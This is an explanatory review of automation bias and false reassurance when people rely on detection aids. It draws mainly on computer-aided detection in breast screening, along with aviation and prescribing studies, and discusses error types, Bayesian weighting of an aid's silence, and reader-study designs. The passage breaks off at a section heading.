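# Automation bias and false reassurance when people rely on AI detection and evaluation tools

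## What automation bias and false reassurance are

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching and judging for oneself, even when the aid is wrong. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist may examine a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on the image. If the software fails to mark a cancer that a careful radiologist could find, the radiologist may look over the image, see no marks, and pass it as normal.

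Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, collected mammograms of this kind to study how screening staff respond to them. They pointed out that CAD can miss a cancer in two ways. It can place no prompts (the usual word for CAD marks) anywhere on the mammogram, or it can place prompts on harmless tissue but none on the cancer. If a radiologist misses the cancer too, that single case is weak evidence of the software's influence, because the radiologist might have missed it without CAD. Measuring that influence requires comparing people who have the aid with people who do not.

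An "aid" is any tool that marks, scores, sorts or judges items for a person who then decides. The "reader" is the person who decides, with or without an aid.

### How the terms differ

People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. They make an error of commission when they act on a wrong flag or recommendation, as when a reader sends a healthy woman for further tests because the aid flagged normal tissue. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues included both errors in their definition of the bias and attributed them to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

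*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Read strictly, this definition excludes the case of the unmarked mammogram, because the software recommended nothing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the bias more broadly as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and counts overlooked problems among the results.

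*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system's cue, or its silence, without consulting easily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. For example, if the software left a cancer unmarked, a radiologist who never properly searched that area of the image would show the weak form. A radiologist who noticed a faint mass there but dismissed it because it was unmarked would show the strong form. Both forms require that contrary evidence was available, so a radiologist who missed a cancer that was not visible on the image did not make a biased decision.

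Complacency overlaps with automation bias. The word usually refers to slack monitoring, in which the operator stops checking whether the automation is working. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias shows up in the decision itself and does not need a second task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found it among people who were reading scans and heart traces with nothing else to do. Jovchevski and colleagues also think that weak automation bias and complacency have much in common, which seems right, since an observer who sees only the missed cancer will often be unable to tell them apart.

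False reassurance is unwarranted confidence that nothing is wrong, held because an aid reported nothing. It can lead to an error of omission, but it can also occur without any error. Suppose a reader trusts a poor aid and, after a glance, passes a mammogram the aid left unmarked. If the woman is healthy, the decision was correct but the confidence was unwarranted. Because most people screened are healthy, most false reassurance looks harmless in this way, and nobody will discover it by checking outcomes one at a time.

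People also fail in the opposite direction, by ignoring an aid that is right. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defined the standard terms. Use is operators' voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would do better than manual methods, because the operator trusts it less than it deserves. More recent work uses the term algorithm aversion, after 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues which found that people who have seen an algorithm err tend to discount or override it afterwards, even when it outperforms human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues note that all but one of the studies that attribute automation bias to excessive trust omit this opposite tendency. The omission matters in practice because making readers more suspicious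 of an aid may only replace misuse with disuse.

### Where the ideas came from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses automation in chemical plants, in power stations and on flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches for rare failures and takes over when one occurs. But manual skill deteriorates without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. The operator may therefore be out of practice when they have to take over, at a time when the job calls for more skill than usual. The first operators of an automated plant could draw on what they had learned from running it by hand, but Bainbridge doubted that the next generation would have that experience.

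She also doubted that people could monitor automation well. Earlier vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. If an automatic alarm is added, someone still has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor a system closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She did not assume that operators always trust machines too much, since she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators switched the process to manual.

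Bainbridge supported her argument with examples rather than an experiment, and it does not fully apply to every aid. A radiologist using CAD still looks at every mammogram and so keeps some practice. Her point about lost skill applies more strongly when an aid handles the easy cases and people see only the rest.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias in flight simulators in the 1990s. In a 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another trial, in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters reminded them beforehand of five other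 indicators of an engine fire, then sent a false fire message during the flight. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, but later stated in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

These were errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to attribute to the aid, because people miss things without aids too. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) therefore compared aided and unaided people on the same events. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended the response.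 The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

Each participant faced 100 events. The aid was right on 88 and gave no message on six. On the other six it gave a wrong instruction, which the instruments contradicted. The aided group missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for the unaided group. (The discussion in Skitka's report puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but her average implies 59%.) Aided participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

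The experiment's overall result is less well known than those figures. Over all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided group 83.68. The aided group had about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. In the abstract of the published article, Skitka and her co-authors write that unaided participants outperformed aided ones on a monitoring task, which is true of the unannounced events but not of the total. An aid can cause errors that people would not otherwise make and still leave them better off on average. Whether it is worth using depends on how often it fails and how serious each kind of error is, which can't be determined from a simulator in which every event counts the same.

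In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors. She had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, varied their training, and showed half of them the word "Verify" with each instruction from the aid. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six, and neither a partner, nor the training, nor the reminder changed that number significantly. Participants whose training explained both kinds of error made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but ordering people to verify the aid's instructions did not reduce commission errors. Omission errors, which occur when the aid gives no alert, were therefore harder to reduce, at least among students who had only a short practice session and a joystick to attend to.

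### The vocabulary of screening

Much of the best evidence on automated aids comes from cancer screening, which has its own terms. The example below uses invented numbers for one reader who examines the mammograms of 1,000 women.

| | Cancer present | No cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Passed as normal | 2 | 950 | 952 |
| All women | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall means calling a screened person back for further tests. It is not a diagnosis, and here five out of six recalled women are healthy. Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the problem is present, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the reader catches, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that the reader correctly passes, which is 950 out of 990, or about 96%. Both sensitivity and specificity are necessary because a reader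 who passed everybody would be right about 990 women in 1,000 but would find no cancer.

The two women in the "passed" row matter most for false reassurance. If a doctor diagnoses one of them before her next screening appointment, her cancer is called an interval cancer. Some interval cancers are not the reader's mistake, because the tumour was invisible on the earlier image or grew afterwards. In the British trial of CAD that preceded the work of Alberdi and colleagues, a panel of radiologists reviewed the old films of the interval cancers and classed them as misses before they went into the test.

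Double reading, in which two readers examine each screening image, takes a lot of staff time. That British trial was designed partly to test whether less qualified staff using CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. Skitka's result with pairs gives some reason for caution about double reading, but the situations differ because her pilots and co-pilots shared one display and one aid, whereas two readers can work separately.

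Sensitivity and specificity mean different things for the software than for a reader. Alberdi and colleagues define a reader's sensitivity as the proportion of cancers recalled, and CAD's as the proportion correctly prompted. The system in their study had a sensitivity of around 90% in an earlier evaluation, with about two prompts per case. In their own test set its specificity was 27%, meaning that nearly three quarters of the normal cases carried at least one prompt. No screening programme could tolerate a reader who recalled that many healthy women, but the rate was tolerable for CAD because a prompt only tells the reader to look again.

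### The forms an aid takes

CAD prompts are one kind of output among several, and each has its own way of leaving a problem unflagged:

- Marks on an image. A missed problem has no mark, although harmless places nearby may have one.
- A risk score for the whole case. A missed problem gets a low number, and the reader may not learn which part of the image produced it.
- A "normal" label, which puts the reassurance into words.
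- A written critique, such as a list of faults in a piece of code or in an AI system's answer. The fault that matters is absent from a list that may otherwise be long and accurate.
- A pass or fail verdict, as in an automated safety test of an AI model. A missed problem comes out as a pass.

When an aid only marks suspected problems, the reader has to infer from the absence of marks that all is well. A "normal" label or a pass makes that conclusion explicit, which blurs the line between the two errors. A reader who accepts a wrong "normal" label has followed a recommendation, which sounds like commission, but has also missed a problem that the aid did not flag, which is omission. Counting these cases as omissions is more useful because the harm is the same as with the unmarked mammogram, and both can be tested by giving readers cases in which the aid has missed a problem and measuring how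 many they catch.

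## How a tool's silence changes what people look for and decide

The weak and strong forms of automation bias need different remedies. An instruction to search the whole image might help a radiologist who stopped looking, but it wouldn't help one who looked and then deferred to the software. Researchers have proposed several such ways that a tool's silence can lead people to miss a problem, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

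### The reader searches less

Direct evidence for this route comes from drug prescribing, where software checks a prescription and shows an alert if it detects a danger. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) measured how much people consulted drug references while prescribing. Participants spent proportionately less time on the references when they had the alert software. Fewer of them opened the relevant reference when the software was wrong than when they had no software. Participants who consulted the references less made more errors of omission and commission. A related experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that incorrect software raised omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the condition, although correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

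Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains such results by how operators divide their attention. They cannot check everything, so they focus on whatever seems most likely to need it. If an aid has been reliable, they pay less attention to the raw information behind it, such as the gauges, the drug reference or the unmarked parts of an image. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they conclude that lighter checking is safe, and the habit strengthens. Noticing a failure weakens it. The account also covers some experiments in which participants opened the display that contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, apparently without taking in what the display showed.

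This habit can easily persist in screening, because a radiologist who misses an unmarked cancer may not hear of it for a year or more, if ever. However, the prescribing experiment gives only mixed support to the attention account. If scarce attention were the whole problem, harder prescriptions and interruptions should have made it worse, but neither had any effect.

People may not notice when they check less carefully. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, their confidence rose and the work felt easier, even when they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

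### Checking takes effort

How much people check also depends on how hard checking is. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people with no competing task and linked it to the mental work of verifying the aid's output. They cautioned that few of the studies they reviewed reported a statistical comparison with people who had no aid.

A tool's silence takes more work to verify than an alert. A radiologist can check a mark by examining one spot, but to check that the absence of marks is correct, they have to search the whole image, as they would have without the aid.

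The International AI Safety Report (2026) supports the point about effort with an experiment on 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correction took extra work. The experiment comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), and its full results are less one-sided. The researchers showed online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure above it "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. They had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Some workers could reject a figure just by clicking "incorrect", while others also had to type in the right one.

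The workers who had to type rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher than the other group's (68% against 66%), but about the same after the researchers adjusted for differences between workers. The extra effort therefore made people more likely to accept the AI system's answers without making them less accurate overall. Equal accuracy would not be very reassuring in cancer screening, where accepting a wrong "normal" usually does far more harm than querying a correct one.

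The typing requirement changed the effort needed to correct an error. The results for different kinds of error are better evidence about the effort needed to find one. Workers caught 82% of errors in which a figure was misspelt, for example with two digits confused, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could not be recognised without applying the accounting rules. Each kind appeared in very few tables, so these differences may partly reflect the particular tables.

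A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference to performance. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong didn't matter either. This counts against the idea that people become more vigilant after an aid fails, unless the workers did not notice the failures.

Online workers may also be a poor guide to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies it covers found automation bias in online workers with no stake in the task. Most studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker bias or none. Expertise does not fully protect people, though, because some of the clearest evidence on the effects of a tool's silence comes from experienced breast-screening staff.

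### The reader sees the problem but dismisses it

*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on breast screening by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a new analysis of the paper forms from the earlier British trial of CAD. Fifty readers had used these forms to mark the places that worried them and rate how suspicious each one looked. The researchers compared the same readers with and without prompts, using 5,839 reports on 59 cancers. With CAD, readers were less likely to detect a cancer that CAD had not marked, or to consider it malignant. When CAD did mark a lesion, they tended to rate it as more suspicious, even if they would have considered it anyway. The designers had meant the prompts only to draw attention to a place, but readers also treated them as evidence about what was there.

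Hartswood and colleagues saw the same thing in reading rooms, in fieldwork the chapter cites. One reader said she would probably have let a case go if the tool had not prompted her, but would now probably recall the woman. Other readers took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. The device's labelling warned users against dismissing a finding because the software had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that such a warning helps people who do not realise they are doing this.

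They also describe a subtler possibility. Under the usual procedure, the reader makes a provisional decision before seeing the prompts. A reader who would normally recall a woman with an ambiguous shadow might settle more readily on a provisional "no recall" because the prompts are still to come. If the shadow is a difficult cancer, the software will probably leave it unmarked, and the provisional decision will stand. The reader has followed the procedure, and the missing prompt did not change their decision, but they have missed a cancer they would have caught without the software. This is a conjecture, and no experiment in the chapter isolates the effect. If it is right, an audit of only the decisions changed after the prompts appeared will not find the problem.

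### A mark in the wrong place ends the search

False prompts may also cause readers to miss a cancer elsewhere in the image. A similar effect, called satisfaction of search, occurs when radiologists work without software. After finding one abnormality, they become more likely to miss another, even though eye tracking shows that they often look straight at the one they miss. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a false prompt could similarly take up time and attention that the reader would otherwise spend on the rest of the image.

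In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, seven radiologists read mammograms without computer prompts marking suspicious areas, and under four prompting conditions of varying quality. When the prompts caught fewer cancers and marked more harmless places, the radiologists missed more cancers in the unprompted areas. Distraction would explain this, but so would reliance on the tool's silence, because an area without a prompt looks unusually safe if most images carry false ones.

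Other results suggest that an image with no marks does more harm than one with a misplaced mark. In the British trial, about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were for a harmless part of the image, both with and without CAD. In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi's group, the gap between readers with and without CAD was widest for cancers on images that had no marks.

### A "low risk" label lowers expectations

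A reader who sees a low-risk label before opening a case starts the search expecting to find nothing, and research on visual search suggests that this could make them miss more. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In this low-prevalence effect, people who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner and need more evidence before they say that something is there.

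Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal cases to a hospital's ordinary breast-screening workload, and the radiologists there missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

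An aid that sorts cases by risk creates a low-risk group in which cancer is even rarer than in screening as a whole. The low-prevalence effect implies that readers will miss a larger share of the cancers in that group, even if they never consciously rely on the label. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians seem most inclined to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for confirmation when the advice is that a case is normal. It adds that a usually reliable system can assign a low risk with high confidence to a patient unlike those in its training data, and a busy clinician may not question it.

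However, radiologists do not seem over-reassured when asked directly what a negative result means. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) gave 28 radiologists the prevalence of cancer, a CAD system's error rates and its result for a mammogram they could not see, then asked for the probability of cancer. Their answers were too high by an average of 30 percentage points and took too little account of prevalence. They overestimated the risk even when the correct answer was zero because the system never missed a cancer and had reported none. The task was far from clinical work, and a person who overstates a risk when asked for a number may still search a low-risk image less thoroughly. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that false reassurance is simply a belief that the aid makes no mistakes.

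### The problem is outside the aid's task

An aid that looks for lung nodules will not mark a swollen aorta, however dangerous it is. The reader may still take the absence of marks to mean that the scan is normal. People narrow their search in this way even without software. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted in the scan. In another study, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

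Shin tested whether AI models do something similar. He wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When he asked four models to report everything significant, they mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. In a trial of 24 scenarios, a separate AI reviewer given open-ended instructions recovered every omitted finding.

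The texts were constructed, other language models judged the answers, and the models tested included GPT-4o, which is now old. Shin also found large differences between models, including one that usually reported the danger whatever its instructions. He did not test whether a human reader would notice the omission. A detailed and accurate account of the nodule could make the omission harder to notice, because it suggests that the examination was thorough.

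### Responsibility feels shared

People may also search less because they feel the aid has taken over part of the responsibility. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* raises this possibility, but there is little evidence for it. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on personnel selection, the researchers told some participants that they were responsible for the decision. In the first task, these participants spent an average of 207 seconds on one level of the applicants' information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group, although they clicked slightly more often. Each group had only about 30 people, who varied widely, so the results don't clearly show that a sense of responsibility changes how much people check.

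Two other results suggest that sharing responsibility is not the main cause. Skitka's students who had a human partner as well as an aid did not make significantly more omission errors than students working alone. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians reading chest X-rays did about 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a colleague. Ordinary deference to advice seems enough to explain that result, without a special willingness to shift blame to machines.

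### What silence is worth

Not all reliance on a tool's silence is bias. If the tool is any good, its silence is evidence that nothing is wrong, and a sensible reader should give it some weight but has to judge how much.

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The aid marks 90% of the mammograms with cancer and 70% of the normal ones. (That is a lot of false marks, but close to the rate in the test set that Alberdi's group used in 2004.)

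| | Cancer | No cancer | All women | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 54 | 6,958 | 7,012 | 0.77% |
| Unmarked | 6 | 2,982 | 2,988 | 0.20% |
| All women | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 | 0.60% |

If the mammogram has no marks, the woman's risk falls from 0.6% to 0.2%, which is still about one in 500.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of cancer by a likelihood ratio. For silence, the ratio is the share of cancers the aid leaves unmarked (10%) divided by the share of normal cases it leaves unmarked (30%), or one third. For a mark, it is 90% / 70%, or about 1.3. Silence therefore cuts the odds to a third, while a mark raises them by less than a third. Alberdi and colleagues likewise note that when most prompts are false, the absence of prompts is more informative than their presence. They conclude that telling readers to ignore missing prompts could be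 "normatively incorrect", meaning that readers who obeyed would not make the best use of the evidence. They still think this simple rule is worth trying, but doubt that readers could follow it.

The calculation gives the average risk in the unmarked group, but not how difficult the six remaining cancers are to see. They are unlikely to be typical of the original 60. In the British trial, CAD tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled anyway and to miss most of those that readers missed without it. This may be because the same faint or ambiguous cancers are hard for both software and people to detect, or because the software's errors lead readers into errors of their own. Alberdi and colleagues think both explanations apply.

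Suppose a reader misses 20% of all cancers. If the reader's misses were unrelated to the aid's, the reader would miss about one of the six unmarked cancers. But if the aid is least useful for the cancers the reader most needs help with, and the reader misses 60% of those six, the reader would be expected to miss between three and four, even before any false reassurance.

Readers would have missed some of those cancers anyway. The tool's silence does harm when it leads a reader to miss a difficult cancer they would have found alone, so it can affect skilled readers most. In the exploratory analysis by Alberdi and colleagues, CAD tended to help less sensitive readers with easy cancers and to hurt highly sensitive readers on difficult ones. They also cite a study of spelling and grammar checkers in which errors the software missed harmed skilled writers more than less skilled ones.

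Experience may not correct the problem either. A reader who works through all 2,988 unmarked mammograms will see 2,982 that were correctly left unmarked, and will learn about the six exceptions only if someone eventually diagnoses them and reports back. Alberdi and colleagues therefore reject as over-optimistic the assumption that users stop making such errors once they have learned an aid's strengths and weaknesses.

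### Where reliance becomes bias

In a second invented example, a radiologist sees a faint mass and would put the chance of cancer at 6% without the aid. She recalls women for further tests if their risk is above 3%. The aid has not marked the mass. If she uses the average figures above and cuts the odds to a third, the risk falls to about 2%, and she passes the woman as normal.

But suppose that for faint masses like this one, the aid marks only 50% of the cancers and 40% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 50% / 60%, or about 0.83, so the risk falls only to about 5% and she should recall the woman. Her mistake was to rely on the aid's average performance when it did much worse on faint masses. If the aid was never built to find a problem, it stays silent whether or not the problem is there, so the ratio is 1 and the silence should not change the reader's judgment.

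Relying on an aid's silence is justified as long as the reader gives it no more weight than the aid's record on similar cases supports, and combines it with what the image shows. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a strong form of automation bias, in which a person knows of contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. This is harder to recognise than it sounds, because a radiologist who overrules her own mild suspicion when a very good aid is silent may be weighing the evidence correctly. The same decision would be biased if the aid were poor at cases like the one in front of her.

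Searching less can also be reasonable if time is short and the reader uses the time saved on riskier cases. But the 0.2% figure cannot justify a quick look if the reader or a colleague then treats it as a full independent search. That counts the aid's silence twice, first as a reason to search less and then as a result that the search confirmed.

Readers seldom have the figures they need. Manufacturers and trials usually report an aid's sensitivity over all cancers, but a reader looking at a faint mass needs to know the aid's sensitivity to faint masses.

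### People also reject correct advice

Some evidence suggests that people are, if anything, too reluctant to follow AI systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. They rejected correct advice much more often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively.

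The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The comparison includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as the design would produce if it counted every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If those trials were counted, some of the people recorded as rejecting correct advice may have kept a correct answer that the AI system had confirmed. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, their estimates of how often people followed it rose to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

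The difference between cadets and the public is better established, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain it. But the cadets also did better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, as a sensible user should.

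Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tested only errors of commission. Participants either received advice or, in the control condition, had no chance to revise their answer, so the experiment could not show whether an aid's silence would have led them to miss something. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, treat wrong advice and missing advice as different failures for this reason. The cadets had already chosen an answer when the advice arrived and could reject it by leaving their answer unchanged, but a radiologist reading a mammogram that the aid has left unmarked has to find the cancer unprompted. Someone who readily overrules an aid's explicit advice could therefore still miss what it doesn't mark.

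## Testing readers on cases the tool gets wrong

To measure how people respond when an aid flags nothing, researchers need cases in which the aid missed a problem, and a measure of how well readers do on the same cases without it. Ordinary samples contain few such cases, because an aid that often missed problems would not be worth using.

### Why an ordinary comparison can hide the harm

Most evaluations of aids are reader studies, in which readers judge cases with and without the aid and the researchers already know the right answers. Alberdi and colleagues describe a large British trial of CAD prompts, which Taylor and colleagues published in 2004. Fifty readers examined 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. Thirty readers were radiologists, and the rest were radiographers or breast clinicians. Each read every case with and without prompts, in random order and at least a week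 apart. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

When Alberdi's group obtained the raw data, they found effects that the averages had hidden. The averages alone could suggest that the readers ignored the prompts, but CAD had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers. Readers reversed their own recall decision on about 28% of cases between the two readings. Some of this was probably ordinary inconsistency, but when readers had been unsure about a normal case without CAD, their decision with CAD tended to be closer to the right one. Their decisions on cancers showed no such improvement.

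*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) then looked at which part of the image had led to each recall. On the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed, readers recalled the woman for the right feature 1,254 times with CAD and 1,242 times without it. The totals were nearly equal because, with CAD, these correct recalls rose for cancers it had marked and fell for those it had not.

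With a better aid, the harm would be even harder to see. Suppose a test set has 80 cancers, and the aid marks 72 and misses eight. Readers' detection of the marked cancers rises from 80% to 85% with the aid, a gain of 3.6 cancers per reader. Their detection of the unmarked ones falls from 60% to 30%, a loss of 2.4. Overall sensitivity rises from 78% to 79.5%, so the researchers report a small improvement.

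In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported that the radiologists distinguished cancer from normal tissue more accurately with AI support. Eye tracking showed that they also spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers took as a sign of more efficient search. This helps when the cancer is in a suspicious area, but if the AI has missed the cancer, looking less at the rest of the breast could lead radiologists to miss it too. That risk is hard to measure in a set with 75 cancers, because the AI may have missed only a handful of them.

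Collecting enough of the AI tool's errors from ordinary mammograms is slow. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and the tool misses one cancer in ten, researchers need more than 33,000 mammograms to get 20 missed cancers. They therefore usually select cases the tool got wrong or write incorrect output for it themselves.

### The 2004 experiment on missed cancers

Alberdi and colleagues chose 60 cases from the CAD manufacturer's own collection, 30 of them cancers. CAD had missed 20 of the cancers, nine with no prompts and eleven with prompts only in the wrong places. A typical set of 60 in the British trial had contained about five cancers that CAD missed. The researchers kept the number of correctly marked cancers and the rate of false prompts close to those of the earlier sets, so that readers would not notice how much worse CAD performed on this one.

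Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read these cases with CAD. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, because they only wanted to estimate how often readers fail when CAD fails. But the readers' average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. The researchers could not tell whether CAD had misled the readers or the cancers were simply hard to detect, so they asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without CAD. This group's sensitivity was 68%.

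The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Its rows sort the cases by CAD's output, even though the second group saw no prompts.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers, marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases, false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. After six experienced readers reviewed the cancers again, knowing where each one was, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. The researchers reclassified these as normal and repeated the analysis. Sensitivity on the remaining 24 was 61% with CAD and 73% without, and for unmarked cancers it was 33% with CAD and 54% without. Both differences were still statistically significant, so invisible cancers do not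 explain the lower sensitivity with CAD.

The lack of randomisation is a more serious problem. The researchers designed the second study in response to the first, so they could not assign readers to groups at random. They considered the groups equivalent, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The CAD group also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, although that difference was not significant. The CAD group's odds of recalling a case were about half the other group's in most rows and about a third for unmarked cancers, or about 0.4 times if the probably invisible cancers are excluded.

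The CAD readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, in which case the fall from 46% to 21% overstates the effect of the missing marks. Using CAD may also have made them more reluctant in general. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only five unmarked cancers remained after the reanalysis.

One detail suggests that the unaided group recalled women more readily. No reader with CAD recalled either of two cancers that the experienced readers had rated as nearly undetectable, but six unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. If those cancers were invisible, the unaided readers must have reacted to something harmless.

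### The same readers twice, or separate groups

Having each reader judge every case both with and without the aid removes differences between groups. This design also needs fewer readers, because readers vary so much. In the unaided group of the 2004 study, individual readers' sensitivity ranged from 50% to 87%.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used this design with ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the cases so that the system missed the cancer in 14, raised a false alarm in 14, and was right about 26 cancers and six normal cases.

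On the 14 missed cancers, median sensitivity fell from 71% when readers worked alone to 39% with the AI system, or from ten cancers to between five and six. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's report on the full paper published in *Radiology* in July 2026, gives a p-value of 0.002. If the test compared the ten readers' scores in the two rounds, that is the lowest p-value ten pairs can produce, and it means all ten readers did worse with the AI system.

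This is better evidence than the 2004 experiment that an aid's misses cause readers' misses, because the same people read in both conditions. The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of about one every half minute. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that reduced search effort led to the undetected lesions. But a change this small may not be the main cause of a large fall in detection. Readers may also have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

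The researchers also found slightly shorter fixations, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Their abstract reports this difference for the false alarms, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. Eye-tracking results also vary between studies. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study on chest X-rays, found that readers took longer when CAD marks were on the screen.

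### Real or simulated output

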